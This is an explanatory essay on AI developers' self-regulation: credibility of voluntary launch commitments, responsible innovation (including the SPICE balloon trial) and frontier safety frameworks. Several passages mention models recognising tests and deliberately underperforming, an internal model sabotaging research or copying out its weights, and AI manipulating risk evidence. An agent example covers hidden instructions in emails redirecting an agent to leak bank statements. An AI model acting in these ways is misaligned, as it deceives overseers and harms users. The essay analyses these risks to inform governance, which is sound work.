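# AI developers' self-regulation: responsible innovation duties and when voluntary launch controls can be trusted

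## What self-regulation means and what makes it credible

Self-regulation means that a firm or an industry writes, applies and enforces its own rules. Lawyers and advertisers have long regulated themselves, and the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models now do so too. A developer largely decides for itself which tests to run on a new model, which results would be alarming and whether to release the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, found that most efforts to manage AI risk remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of them into law.

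### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

Under ordinary state regulation, a legislature or agency writes the rules, inspects firms and punishes offenders. Self-regulation is at the opposite end of the spectrum, with co-regulation in between. In their *Interinstitutional agreement on better law-making* (2003), the European Parliament, Council and Commission distinguished the two by who sets the aim. In co-regulation, a law sets the objective and entrusts firms, unions or associations with reaching it, while in self-regulation those parties adopt guidelines "amongst themselves and for themselves". The three institutions ruled out both methods where fundamental rights or important political choices are at stake, and one could argue that this should include the launch of a dangerous AI model.

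Ogus (1997), in *Self-Regulation*, places real arrangements on two scales. The first is independence from government, which ranges from rules private to a single firm to rules that a minister must approve. The second is legal force, which ranges from standards that firms may ignore, through norms whose breach leads to ostracism, to rules that courts enforce. A firm can therefore be legally bound by a rule it wrote alone. Ogus adds that lawyers usually reserve the term "self-regulation" for constraints on a whole group of firms. In AI the term has to cover single firms too, because developers publish their own frontier safety frameworks (policies for finding and limiting severe risks from their most capable models) as well as signing joint pledges.

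Enforced self-regulation combines privately written rules with public enforcement. Braithwaite (1982) proposed it in *Enforced Self-Regulation* as a way to control corporate crime. The government compels each company to write rules for its own circumstances. Citizens' groups may comment on the rules before an agency approves them or sends them back as too weak. The company then pays for its own inspectors, while the state's inspectors mainly check that the company's are independent and tough. Breaking an approved rule is an offence. If management overrules the compliance director, the director must tell the agency or face prosecution. Ayres and Braithwaite later revised and expanded the proposal in *Responsive Regulation* (1992).

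Braithwaite, a criminologist who drew on interviews with over 200 senior executives, wanted the state involved because firms may be more able than governments to police their own conduct but are not necessarily more willing. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) applies roughly half of his scheme to AI. It requires large developers to write, publish and comply with their own framework, but it sets no minimum standard for what the framework contains, as Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*.

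### Frontier models and high-risk launches

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. The State of California classifies a general-purpose model as frontier if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses capability instead and sets no fixed number. Computation is the more practical legal test because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but capability is closer to what people worry about.

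A launch is high-risk when the model could contribute to severe harm if its safeguards failed. The threshold for severe harm is a matter of choice. California defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have contributed by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

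A launch usually starts before the public gets access, with the company using the model internally for some time. Delaney and colleagues report that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before releasing it, and they think the gap has since shortened. Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it.

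In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect companies to keep a growing number of their best systems internal, possibly permanently, because a model that speeds up AI research gives its owner an advantage over rivals. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) use a wider definition that includes any model doing privileged work in the company, such as generating training data or testing other models, even if customers can use it too. The wider definition seems better for judging risk, because releasing a model to customers does not reduce its access to the company's systems.

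Internal use matters mainly because an internal model may be able to reach the training infrastructure, the company's code and the model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Employees may also have versions without the usual safety filters. Even without a public release, a misbehaving model could sabotage research or copy its weights out of the company, and a malicious employee could do much the same. Outsiders would have trouble noticing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes far less public knowledge of how companies decide on internal use than of how they decide on external release. Answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025) differ on whether outside safety tests finished before or after broad internal use. A pre-deployment control is a test, safeguard or approval that a developer must complete before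 putting a model to use, so it can come months too late if "use" means public use.

### The argument for leaving it to developers

The case for self-regulation goes roughly like this:

1. Developers know the risks of their models better than anyone else does.
2. Law moves more slowly than the models.
3. Developers have their own reasons to avoid harm.
4. Therefore, rules that developers write and enforce on themselves will control the risks of a launch better than rules imposed by the state.

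The first two premises are about ability and the third is about willingness. Someone who accepts the first two but rejects the third has an argument for Braithwaite's scheme, in which the firm supplies the knowledge and the state compels it to comply, but not for self-regulation.

One way to test the first premise is to compare company inspectors with government ones, as Braithwaite did at an Australian drug plant with an American parent. The parent company normally sent three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for over a week. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew in advance. The equivalent for AI would be to give the developer's testers and an outside team the same model with the same access, then count the dangerous abilities each group finds. Equal access matters because developers may know more only because they share so little, in which case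 the premise is true but gives no reason to leave them alone. A list of hazards that developers missed and other people found after launch would also help. And an AI company may understand its training run very well but have only a vague idea of how hospitals, or other places that use its model, work.

The second premise depends on how long the law takes to change after a new danger appears, and how long developers take to change their own rules. Braithwaite argues that law changes slowly because a general rule has to fit every firm, so officials redraft it to meet objections from all of them, while a company's own rule only has to fit that company. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench useless measures if they act early and leave society exposed if they wait for proof. California has tried to keep pace by requiring a yearly review, starting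 in 2027, of its definition of a frontier model, though the reviewing department can only make recommendations. A fair comparison should also record whether each change tightened or loosened the rules, because a company can loosen its own rules as quickly as it can tighten them.

Evidence on the third premise is harder to find. The useful cases are those in which caution cost the developer money and carelessness would mostly have hurt other people, because good behaviour proves little when it costs the developer little. Braithwaite expected voluntary programmes to stop violations that lose the company money, violations that cost nothing to stop, and a few that are profitable only in the short term. He thought companies would commonly ignore their own compliance staff about other violations.

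Developers have motives for care, such as lawsuits, reputation and the wish to keep the state away. The last of these may explain much of their care. Ogus reports studies of advertising and commodity exchanges in which self-regulatory bodies became aggressive only when they saw a threat of government intervention. If AI developers behave the same way, this motive will last only as long as the threat. Ogus also quotes the economist John Kay's view that "with self-regulation, regulatory capture is there from the outset". Capture means that the rule-maker serves the firms it is supposed to restrain.

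### Four tests of a credible promise

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law obliged the developer to make. It is credible if outsiders have good reason to expect the developer to keep it even when keeping it is costly. That comes down to four tests:

1. The promise is clear enough that the developer could break it.
2. The developer has reason to keep it when that is costly.
3. Outsiders can see a breach.
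4. A breach has consequences.

Studies of self-regulation tend to list similar conditions for making it credible. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, the management scholar Andrew King puts direct sanctions first and impartial checking second. The legal scholar Douglas Michael, writing about US programmes that leave compliance decisions to firms, asks for economic incentives to offset the extra costs. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) holds that accountability requires information about conduct and a body that can demand a justification and impose consequences.

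A hypothetical developer could word its promise vaguely or precisely. The vague version might read, "We will test our models rigorously and release them only when it is responsible to do so." The precise version might read, "Before any customer, or any employee outside the test team, uses a new model, an outside laboratory will ask it 200 questions about making biological weapons. If it answers more than 40 correctly, we will hold it back until the laboratory confirms that our safeguards block 99% of such requests. The laboratory will publish its results. If we break this promise, we owe our customers $50 million under their contracts."

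| Test | Vague wording | Precise wording |
|---|---|---|
| Could the developer break it? | Hardly. Any launch can pass as "responsible" | Yes. A score of 41 and a launch without confirmed safeguards is a breach |
| Is there reason to keep it when costly? | The question barely arises, since the promise demands so little | It depends on what waiting costs |
| Can outsiders see a breach? | There is no definite breach to see | Yes for a public launch; early internal use is harder to spot |
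| Does a breach have consequences? | Bad publicity at most | $50 million, if customers can enforce the contracts |

A precise rule does not necessarily pass the second test. Braithwaite cites an argument by Viscusi and Zeckhauser that some firms will break a rule when compliance costs more than the probability of detection multiplied by the cost of getting caught. Suppose the safeguards take six weeks to build and each week of delay costs the developer $20 million, for a total of $120 million. If outsiders have an even chance of detecting a breach and the penalty is $50 million, the expected penalty is only $25 million. A developer that considered only money would launch without the safeguards. At the same odds of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $240 million to change that decision, or the developer's managers would have to value avoiding the danger itself at more than $95 million.

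The precise wording leaves other problems. The developer could withdraw the promise the day before the launch, so it should also state in the promise how and when the terms may change. The laboratory's result might also be wrong. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a model could score 35 in the laboratory and perform much better outside it. The developer would then release a dangerous model while keeping its promise, and nobody would notice. Rost argues that more disclosure is then no longer the right remedy.

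### Adopted, kept, effective

Discussions of self-regulation often conflate whether developers adopted a promise, whether they kept it, and whether it reduced harm compared with what would have happened without it.

Adoption is easy to measure because anyone can count documents. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. Compliance is harder to measure because someone has to compare conduct with wording. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) also counts 12 frameworks and adds that "implementation can be mixed". Measuring reduced harm requires guessing what would have happened without the promise. Suppose ten developers promise to commission an outside test and eight do so. If six of those eight would have commissioned it anyway, the promise changed the conduct of two companies. If neither of the two had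 a dangerous model, the promise prevented no harm.

High compliance can mean that the promise was trivial, and a company that partly keeps a demanding promise may still do some good. Viscusi and Zeckhauser showed that tightening a standard improves the performance of firms that comply but leads others to stop complying, so past some point the overall result gets worse. According to the Tuck School of Business article, King and Michael Lenox found in 1999 that members of the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, Responsible Care, were cutting toxic emissions more slowly than non-members.

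A comparison like that one needs non-members and a harm that happens often enough to measure, and frontier AI is short of both. The State of California already describes safety frameworks as an established practice among the major developers, and the disasters that launch controls are supposed to prevent are rare. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe were 2% a year without controls and 1% with them. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe would then be about 82% without controls and 90% with them, so a quiet decade would be almost no evidence that the controls worked. Near misses and documented cases in which a control stopped or changed a launch that would otherwise have gone ahead are more informative.

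## What responsible research and innovation asks before a launch

Responsible research and innovation (RRI) is an approach in which innovators are expected to foresee the effects of their work, question their own aims, involve the people affected and change course in response. It developed in publicly funded science, where its early subjects included nanotechnology, synthetic biology and climate engineering, and researchers later extended it to computing. In one unusually well-documented case, an RRI review delayed a trial that had already passed its safety checks.

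### The dilemma of control

Writers on responsible research and innovation (RRI) usually start from a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow". For example, a company deciding whether its AI model should answer medical questions has no record of harmed patients before the launch. It may have one five years later, when hospitals have rebuilt their work around the model.

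One response is to look ahead earlier and involve more people. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that RRI writers cite the dilemma far more than they use Collingridge's remedies, many of which concern recovering from mistakes. He wanted decision-makers to keep several technical options open, prefer designs that tolerate error, and stop a technology from becoming too entrenched to change. For AI, these remedies favour a small release that the developer can reverse, and they count heavily against publishing a model's weights early, since no developer can recall the copies.

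René von Schomberg, a European Commission official, wrote the most quoted definition of RRI. It describes a "transparent, interactive process by which societal actors and innovators become mutually responsive", with the aim of making innovation ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable (quoted in Tabarés, Loeber and colleagues, 2022, *Challenges in the implementation of responsible research and innovation across Horizon 2020*). Including desirability takes RRI beyond ordinary risk assessment, because a safe product can still serve a purpose that most people reject.

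In 2013 Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten, three British researchers, broke the idea into four dimensions:

- **Anticipation** means describing the effects that an innovation might have, whether or not anyone intends them.
- **Reflexivity** means examining one's own commitments and assumptions.
- **Inclusion** means deliberating with users, other affected groups and the wider public.
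- **Responsiveness** means answering outside questions and being able to adjust.

Their suggested methods ranged from citizens' juries to moratoriums, like the one geneticists observed before the Asilomar conference of 1975.

The UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which funds university research, turned the four dimensions into verbs: anticipate, reflect, engage and act. EPSRC tells researchers to explore possible impacts without trying to predict them, and to examine their motives as well as their methods. "Act" means using the other three to influence the direction of the research. EPSRC also expects researchers to report any concerns to the council and to their own institution.

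### Duties for an AI developer

All of this was meant for research projects, so an AI developer would have to turn it into steps that someone can complete before a launch. The table shows one way to do this.

| Dimension | What the developer does | Who does it | What record it leaves | What should delay release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | Lists possible harms from normal use, misuse and use by millions, then tests for the worst | The product team, with testers who do not report to it | A dated list of harms, test results and open questions | A severe harm with no tested safeguard |
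| Reflexivity | States why the product should exist in this form, who profits and what would change the plan | The product lead, under questioning from outside the team | A signed statement of aims and assumptions | A central assumption that nobody has checked |
| Inclusion | Puts the plan to the people who would bear the harm, while it can still change | An outside convenor whose fee does not depend on the outcome | The objections, published in the participants' own words | A serious harm that the developer had missed |
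| Responsiveness | Changes, narrows or drops the launch, and prepares to reverse it | An executive with the power to delay | A log that pairs each objection with a change or a reason for refusing | No practical way to withdraw the product |

Suppose a developer plans to launch an agent, an AI system that acts on a user's behalf, with access to the user's email, shopping and bank accounts. Under anticipation, the product team lists what could go wrong. The agent might pay a forged invoice, or follow hidden instructions in an email to send bank statements to a stranger. A violent partner might use it to watch someone's spending. Testers then plant hidden instructions in 1,000 emails, and the agent follows them in 12. Even at this 1.2% failure rate, if two million users each receive one such email a month, the agent will follow the instructions in about 24,000 emails every month. The developer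 should delay the launch until it has a better safeguard, and before retesting, it should write down the failure rate it would accept.

Testing will not show why the agent should pay bills without asking. The team may have assumed that users hate confirmation messages, or the company may earn a commission on every purchase. If the outside questioner finds that nobody has tried a version that drafts payments for the user to approve, the company should try one before launching.

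For inclusion, the convenor might invite fraud staff from banks, people who have lost savings to scams, and people who look after a parent with dementia. Some people at risk will never be users, such as those whose private messages are in a user's inbox. The bank staff might explain that their systems cannot tell the agent from a thief with a stolen password, so banks would have to block honest payments or let thefts through. If the developer had not thought of this, it would have a reason to delay the launch.

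The executive in charge might respond by limiting the launch to 10,000 users, requiring approval for any payment above $50, adding a signal that identifies the agent to banks, and including a switch that stops all payments within an hour. If the engineers cannot build the switch, the executive postpones the launch. If the log records forty objections and no changes, the developer was probably consulting for show.

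An agent like this could stay below every capability threshold in a frontier safety framework, since those thresholds concern severe dangers such as help with weapons. RRI covers a wider range of harms, but it has no agreed point at which a developer must stop. The best-known attempt to set one came from climate research.

### The balloon that never flew

In 2010 EPSRC ran a workshop at which researchers devised projects on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter global warming. One project, Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE), received £1.6 million (Cressey 2012, *Canceled*, in *Nature*). Its scientists wanted to know whether reflective particles high in the atmosphere could cool the Earth, as large volcanic eruptions do. Most of the project was computer modelling and laboratory work, but its engineers also planned a field trial. A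 helium balloon would hold up a one-kilometre hose, and a pump would spray about 150 litres of water from the top. The engineers wanted to see how the balloon and hose moved in the wind, because a full-scale system would have to reach 20 kilometres.

EPSRC made the trial subject to a "stage gate", a checkpoint that the project had to pass before going on. Macnaghten chaired the review panel. His slides, Macnaghten (2023), *Practising responsibility at a UK Funding body*, list its members as an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, someone from civil society and two social scientists. They judged the trial on five criteria:

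1. The trial is safe, and the team has identified and managed the main risks.
2. The trial complies with the relevant regulations.
3. The team can explain the nature and purpose of the project clearly to outsiders.
4. The team has described future applications and their impacts, and will review them as new information emerges.
5. The team has ways of finding out what the public and other interested groups think of those applications.

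The panel passed the trial on safety and legality. It marked the other three criteria "passed pending", so the team still had to work on its public explanation, its account of where the technology might lead, and its consultation.

The team had planned to fly the balloon in October 2011, but the funders postponed the flight to allow for more consultation. According to Scientific American's *U.K. Geoengineering Tests Delayed until Spring*, the delay followed a petition by 60 organisations asking the government to cancel the tests. Winter weather then made a flight before spring difficult.

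*Public Engagement with Biotechnologies Offers Lessons for the Governance of Geoengineering Research* (Stilgoe, Watson and Kuo, 2013) describes the consultation that followed. The researchers interviewed 12 people from environmental and humanitarian groups, 11 scientists and 6 others, and held a workshop for 15 participants. They picked people who would be critical but constructive, so the sample does not represent public opinion. Participants broadly agreed that the balloon posed no direct environmental risk but was still contentious. Most were worried about where the research would lead, and one said, "The purpose was the problem."

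Before anyone proposed SPICE, Peter Davidson, a consultant and mentor at the 2010 workshop, had applied for a patent on a way of delivering particles by balloon. Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled* names two Cambridge engineers as co-applicants, one of them the SPICE investigator Hugh Hunt. Davidson said EPSRC knew he might have intellectual property in the area, but the rest of the team learned the details only a year into the project, and many were uncomfortable. Nobody accused the applicants of wrongdoing, and Hunt said any income would go to climate charities.

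In May 2012 the team called off the trial. Matt Watson, who led SPICE, gave his reasons in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon* (2012). No international rules for such experiments existed, and he personally found the trial "somewhat premature", though many of his colleagues disagreed. The patent also needed sorting out. Both matters would take time to discuss, and the data would lose value as the project neared its end, so any further postponement amounted to cancellation. Hunt said "we've decided we've had enough of waiting", because EPSRC was funding the trial and had not given the go-ahead.

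### Did the method stop the trial?

The stage gate certainly helped to delay the balloon trial. The trial was safe and legal, and the universities' ethics committees had approved it, so without the last three criteria the balloon could well have flown in autumn 2011. Peter Cox, the climate scientist who directed the 2010 workshop, said that the team never passed the stage gate and that this alone was reason enough to postpone.

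But the panel never refused permission. The team cancelled the flight itself, and by then it also faced a patent dispute and a shrinking timetable. None of the five criteria covered who owned the technology, which is a strange omission because the method tells people to examine their motives. The petition also makes the panel's influence harder to judge, because nervous funders might have postponed the flight without any panel. Wider public opposition is a less likely cause, since separate workshops with members of the public found "reluctant acceptance" of the research, according to *A Sociotechnical Framework for Governing Climate Engineering*.

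Most likely, the stage gate delayed the trial long enough for the other problems to end it. Accounts differ on whether the gate would have been enough without the patent. Hunt's suggests that EPSRC's silence would have ended the trial anyway, while Watson's gives more weight to the patent and the missing rules.

For AI, the SPICE balloon case is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Hardly anyone thought the balloon was dangerous, so the case cannot show that RRI catches dangers that safety testing misses. The trial was also easier to give up than a company's next flagship model would be. John Shepherd, who had chaired the Royal Society's study of geoengineering, called it an "optional extra", and almost all the rest of SPICE went ahead.

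SPICE gives a reason to distrust rules that exempt small or indoor work from scrutiny. Stilgoe and colleagues argue that the public will not accept a threshold set by scientists, whether it is based on the level of environmental effect or on whether the work leaves the laboratory. They also point to E-PEACE, an outdoor cloud experiment from about the same time that was clearly relevant to geoengineering. Its researchers did not call it geoengineering, and it escaped some of the attention that SPICE received. An AI developer could similarly avoid attention by calling a launch a "research preview".

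### Responsible innovation on a larger scale

The European Union tried RRI on a much larger scale in Horizon 2020, its research programme for 2014–2020, which had a budget of nearly €80 billion. The European Commission made RRI a priority across the programme. To win support inside the Commission, the unit in charge tied RRI to existing policies, and in practice RRI came to mean six "keys": public engagement, open access, gender equality, ethics, science education and governance. These are worthwhile aims, but a project could do well on several of them without anyone asking whether its product should go ahead.

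For *Improve alignment of research policy and societal values*, Novitzky, Bernstein and colleagues (2020) read the programme's documents, conducted 257 interviews and searched the stated objectives of 13,644 projects for words linked to each key. RRI was prominent in high-level policy, less prominent in the calls for proposals and largely absent from the criteria that evaluators used to choose projects, so applicants had little reason to address it. In an earlier survey of more than 3,100 funded researchers, the vast majority did not know the concept.

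Keyword counts measure only vocabulary, so they can miss a careful project that never uses the approved words. The missing evaluation criteria are better evidence because they show what the Commission was willing to fund.

Tabarés and colleagues looked more closely at eight of the programme's 19 funding lines, using policy documents and 112 interviews. Most of the eight had no meaningful or systematic RRI. At the European Research Council, which funds projects on scientific excellence alone, one interviewee thought RRI took up space in an application that could be used to show the quality of the research. In the Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships, evaluators were told not to consider ethical issues, which went to a separate board, and applicants tended to treat the ethics table as boxes to fill in. Tabarés and colleagues attribute the weak uptake of RRI to conflicts with scientific culture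 and economic aims, a lack of resources, and confusion about what RRI meant.

Neither study measured whether projects that took RRI seriously did less harm. Evidence of any effect on behaviour is thin in the UK too. *The EPSRC's responsible innovation framework* notes that little empirical work has examined whether training in responsible innovation changes how researchers design things.

Meta and Google have both had teams with "responsible innovation" in the name. At Meta, roughly two dozen engineers, ethicists and others looked for possible harms in the company's products. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2022 that Meta had disbanded the team, and the company said that similar work would continue elsewhere. Google's team reviewed projects against the company's published AI principles. In January 2024, Wired reported that the team's leader had left the role and that Google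 was splitting the team up.

The reorganisations show that the review teams had little protection. Each company could break up its own reviewers without asking anyone, whereas the SPICE researchers could not dissolve their panel. A reorganisation does not prove that the reviews got worse, since specialists inside a product group may catch problems earlier than a central team would.

Recent work on AI has not settled what the duties are. *Unravelling Responsible AI* (Reyes-Cruz, Perez Vallejos and colleagues, 2025) treats "responsible AI" as RRI applied to one technology. It covers the 12 systematic reviews of the subject that met its standards, in fields from dentistry to auditing. Five of them never defined responsible AI or responsibility. Frameworks had multiplied, yet reviewers were still asking for ones that people could act on. EPSRC's guidance, last updated in January 2026, says the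 council "does not wish to be prescriptive" about how researchers apply RRI. The *Responsible innovation* page from UKRI, EPSRC's parent body, points companies to a standard called PAS 440, which is also guidance.

### Vague duties, staged consultation and missing leverage

An obvious objection is that nobody can break a duty to "reflect". Even RRI's founders, Owen, Stilgoe and colleagues, concede part of this. They write in *A Framework for Responsible Innovation* that responsible innovation "lacks definition and clarity, both in concept and practice".

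Defenders reply that the looseness is deliberate, because fields differ too much for one rulebook. *Responsible Research and Innovation in the Digital Age* (Jirotka et al., 2017) makes this case for computing, drawing on interviews with British computer scientists, funders and professional bodies. The interviewees doubted that anyone could predict how people would use research. Software can also go from release to mass use within a day, and so many people contribute to it that responsibility is hard to assign. The paper concludes that RRI in computing cannot be prescriptive, and offers researchers questions to work through.

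Questions are useful to a team that wants to do well, but outsiders can't use them to hold the team to anything. SPICE shows that a funder can turn the four dimensions into criteria and record a verdict, though the terms "clear" and "mechanisms" leave plenty to judgement. An AI developer could go about as far by promising to publish its list of harms and its log of objections 30 days before launch. Anyone could see whether it had done so, but it would still be very hard to check whether the list was honest or the reflection sincere. RRI is therefore better at producing promises about procedure than about results.

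Published objections would also help with the worry that a developer can stage a consultation by inviting friendly groups, asking about details after settling everything important, and then advertising that it listened. Jirotka and colleagues accept that people can misuse engagement in this way, and Genus and Stirling warn that consultation by invitation can reinforce decisions already taken. An official who advised Horizon 2020 applicants said that "involvement" in proposals mostly meant communication and seldom let anyone influence the research.

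Consultations would be harder to stage for show if an outsider convened them and they started early. The best test of whether a consultation was genuine is still whether it changed anything. The SPICE team ran its own consultation with people it had chosen, which seems likely to produce approval, yet it then dropped the trial. Uninvited participants also matter. The 60 organisations behind the petition probably influenced the timing as much as anyone at the workshop did.

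The hardest objection to answer is that no research council can tell a frontier developer to wait. The SPICE team waited because EPSRC held the money, but a frontier developer raises its money from investors and customers, who mostly want the product sooner. Genus and Stirling find that RRI writing tends to neglect accountability and contains little about power, a serious omission when the innovator is one of the richest companies in the world.

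Other organisations could in principle take on EPSRC's role. A government or a hospital chain could refuse to buy a model without a published log of objections, and an insurer could charge more to cover one. But each would control only part of the developer's income, and the developer could sell to less demanding customers. Horizon 2020 is also discouraging, because the Commission had nearly €80 billion to attach conditions to and mostly did not make RRI one of them.

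## How developers decide whether to release a high-risk model

Unlike responsible research and innovation, a frontier safety framework states a level of danger at which the developer must act. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three companies' policies, found that they shared much the same core. The companies would test for a model's full abilities, usually during training and before and after deployment, and would halt if their safeguards fell short.

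Put in order, the steps are roughly these:

1. Name the ways in which a model could contribute to severe harm.
2. Set capability thresholds, the levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards.
3. Test whether the model has reached them.
4. Add safeguards.
5. Judge the risk that remains.
6. Decide whether to go ahead.
7. Publish the reasoning.
8. Monitor the model in use, and repeat earlier steps if something changes.

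### Naming the danger and setting the threshold

A developer starts with threat models, which are specific routes from an AI model to a severe harm. Its list of threat models can contain only dangers that someone at the company has thought of and wants to include. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). Five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list. The two companies presumably had much the same evidence, so the choice of which dangers to list depends heavily on judgement.

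The developer then describes the level of ability at which each route becomes a serious worry. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, has four such thresholds:

- **Known chemical and biological weapons.** The model can significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain such weapons and use them.
- **New chemical and biological weapons.** The model can replace the rare expert, one of perhaps a few hundred in the world, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The weapon would have to threaten harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.
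- **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.** "Misaligned" means that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. People rely heavily on the model and give it wide access, so it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- **Automated research.** The model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or AI-driven research has doubled the pace of AI progress.

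Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double the pace, a year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Even a threshold with definite numbers depends on the baseline. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, but AI research kept it steady. AI would then account for half of all progress, but Anthropic specifies that this would not count as a doubling, because the threshold should mark the start of runaway acceleration. That reasoning is defensible, but the company also concedes that the threshold has been hard to define.

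A threshold reflects what a company has agreed to treat as a serious risk. A model just below the threshold may still be unsafe, and nobody can directly measure whether a model can replace a world-leading weapons specialist.

### Why a failed test proves little

Testers usually give a model a stand-in for the dangerous act, such as a break-in on a practice network or exam questions about viruses, and infer from the results how it would perform on the real one.

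If a model breaks into a practice network during a test, that is good evidence that it can break into similar networks. If it fails, that is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the tester may have fallen short at what researchers call elicitation, which means drawing out the abilities a model has. The prompt may have been poor, or the model may have lacked a tool that a criminal would give it. Its safety training may have made it refuse a task it could perform. The model may also have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed.

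Elicitation can fail for mundane reasons. In an October 2024 review of its policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, including chain-of-thought prompting and best-of-N. The first gets the model to reason step by step before it answers, and the second takes the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought there was a low risk that it had substantially underestimated capabilities.

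A model that never completes a dangerous task in testing may still do so for an attacker who tries more times. Suppose a model succeeds 2% of the time, and each attempt is independent. A tester who tries 20 times has a 67% chance of seeing no success, while an attacker who tries 1,000 times is almost certain to get one. After 300 failures and no successes, a tester could be 95% confident that the success rate was below about 1%, but a 1% rate would still give an attacker about ten successes in 1,000 tries. The 300 failures also apply only to the method the tester used, so a different prompt might still work half the time.

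Developers can set a safety margin so that their tests give warning well before a model becomes dangerous. In Anthropic's first policy, this margin was meant to be at least a sixfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms. The company later conceded that its techniques could not support confident predictions of this kind, and in 2024 it dropped the fixed figure. It now argues the case for each model, which is more flexible but gives outsiders less to check.

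In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating AI research in its policy at the time, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than the one before. That seems the right approach when a developer is unsure whether a model is below a threshold, because the developer then does much of the safety work whether or not the model has reached it.

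### Adding safeguards and judging the remaining risk

Crossing a threshold does not normally cancel a launch. It obliges the developer to add safeguards first.

Anthropic's 2024 plan had four layers of protection against misuse. The company would limit who could get less restricted access to the model and use programs called classifiers to check requests and answers as they passed through. It would also run slower checks afterwards to look for patterns, and respond quickly to new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety rules. To prevent theft of the model, developers need ordinary computer security. To guard against sabotage by the model itself, they need to restrict what it can access, review the code it writes and monitor what it does.

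Tests of safeguards are as lopsided as tests of ability, because a forbidden answer proves that there is a hole, while a month without one may mean only that the wrong people were looking. For models that can automate research, Anthropic wants its own staff to be better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. This is a useful comparison that the company could measure, though bounty hunters may be less skilled or persistent than a hostile government.

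Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company will not deploy a model that has reached its "High" threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* rightly objects that this standard is "super vague" and leaves the necessary level of assurance unclear. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes dedicated reports on whether the safeguards work. Internal advisers review these reports before they assess the remaining risk, but the reports can't show that a model meets the standard unless the standard is defined.

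A safety case is a more demanding way to judge the remaining risk. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer might claim that a launch will not noticeably raise the chance of a biological attack, and support this with three further claims:

- Novices get little useful help from the model once the safeguards are on.
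- Few attackers can get around the safeguards.
- Thieves are unlikely to obtain the model's weights.

Each of the three claims needs its own evidence, and a critic can challenge any of them. If the argument depends on all three, and each has an independent 90% chance of being true, the argument has only a 73% chance of holding. Writing it out makes such weaknesses easier to see but does not supply the missing evidence. Anthropic raises the more serious concern that, by the time models reach its automated-research threshold, AI systems may be doing much of the risk analysis and could manipulate the evidence.

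OpenAI wants to apply the idea of safety cases well before release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Full safety cases remain an aspiration, and OpenAI doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because models develop unexpected properties as they improve.

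The developer must also decide what to compare the remaining risk with. Anthropic promises to estimate the absolute risk left after safeguards and to explain whether the benefits justify it. It may also argue from marginal risk, the risk its model adds to what other developers' models already pose. This argument can be sound when a similar model is already on sale. But every developer can make the same argument about the others' models, so the total risk can rise even though each model seems to add little. Anthropic therefore has to publish extra analysis if it relies on this argument when the industry-wide risk is high.

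### Deciding, publishing and monitoring

Executives at both Anthropic and OpenAI decide whether to release a high-risk model, and test scores alone do not determine their decision. The roles of advisers and boards differ between the two companies.

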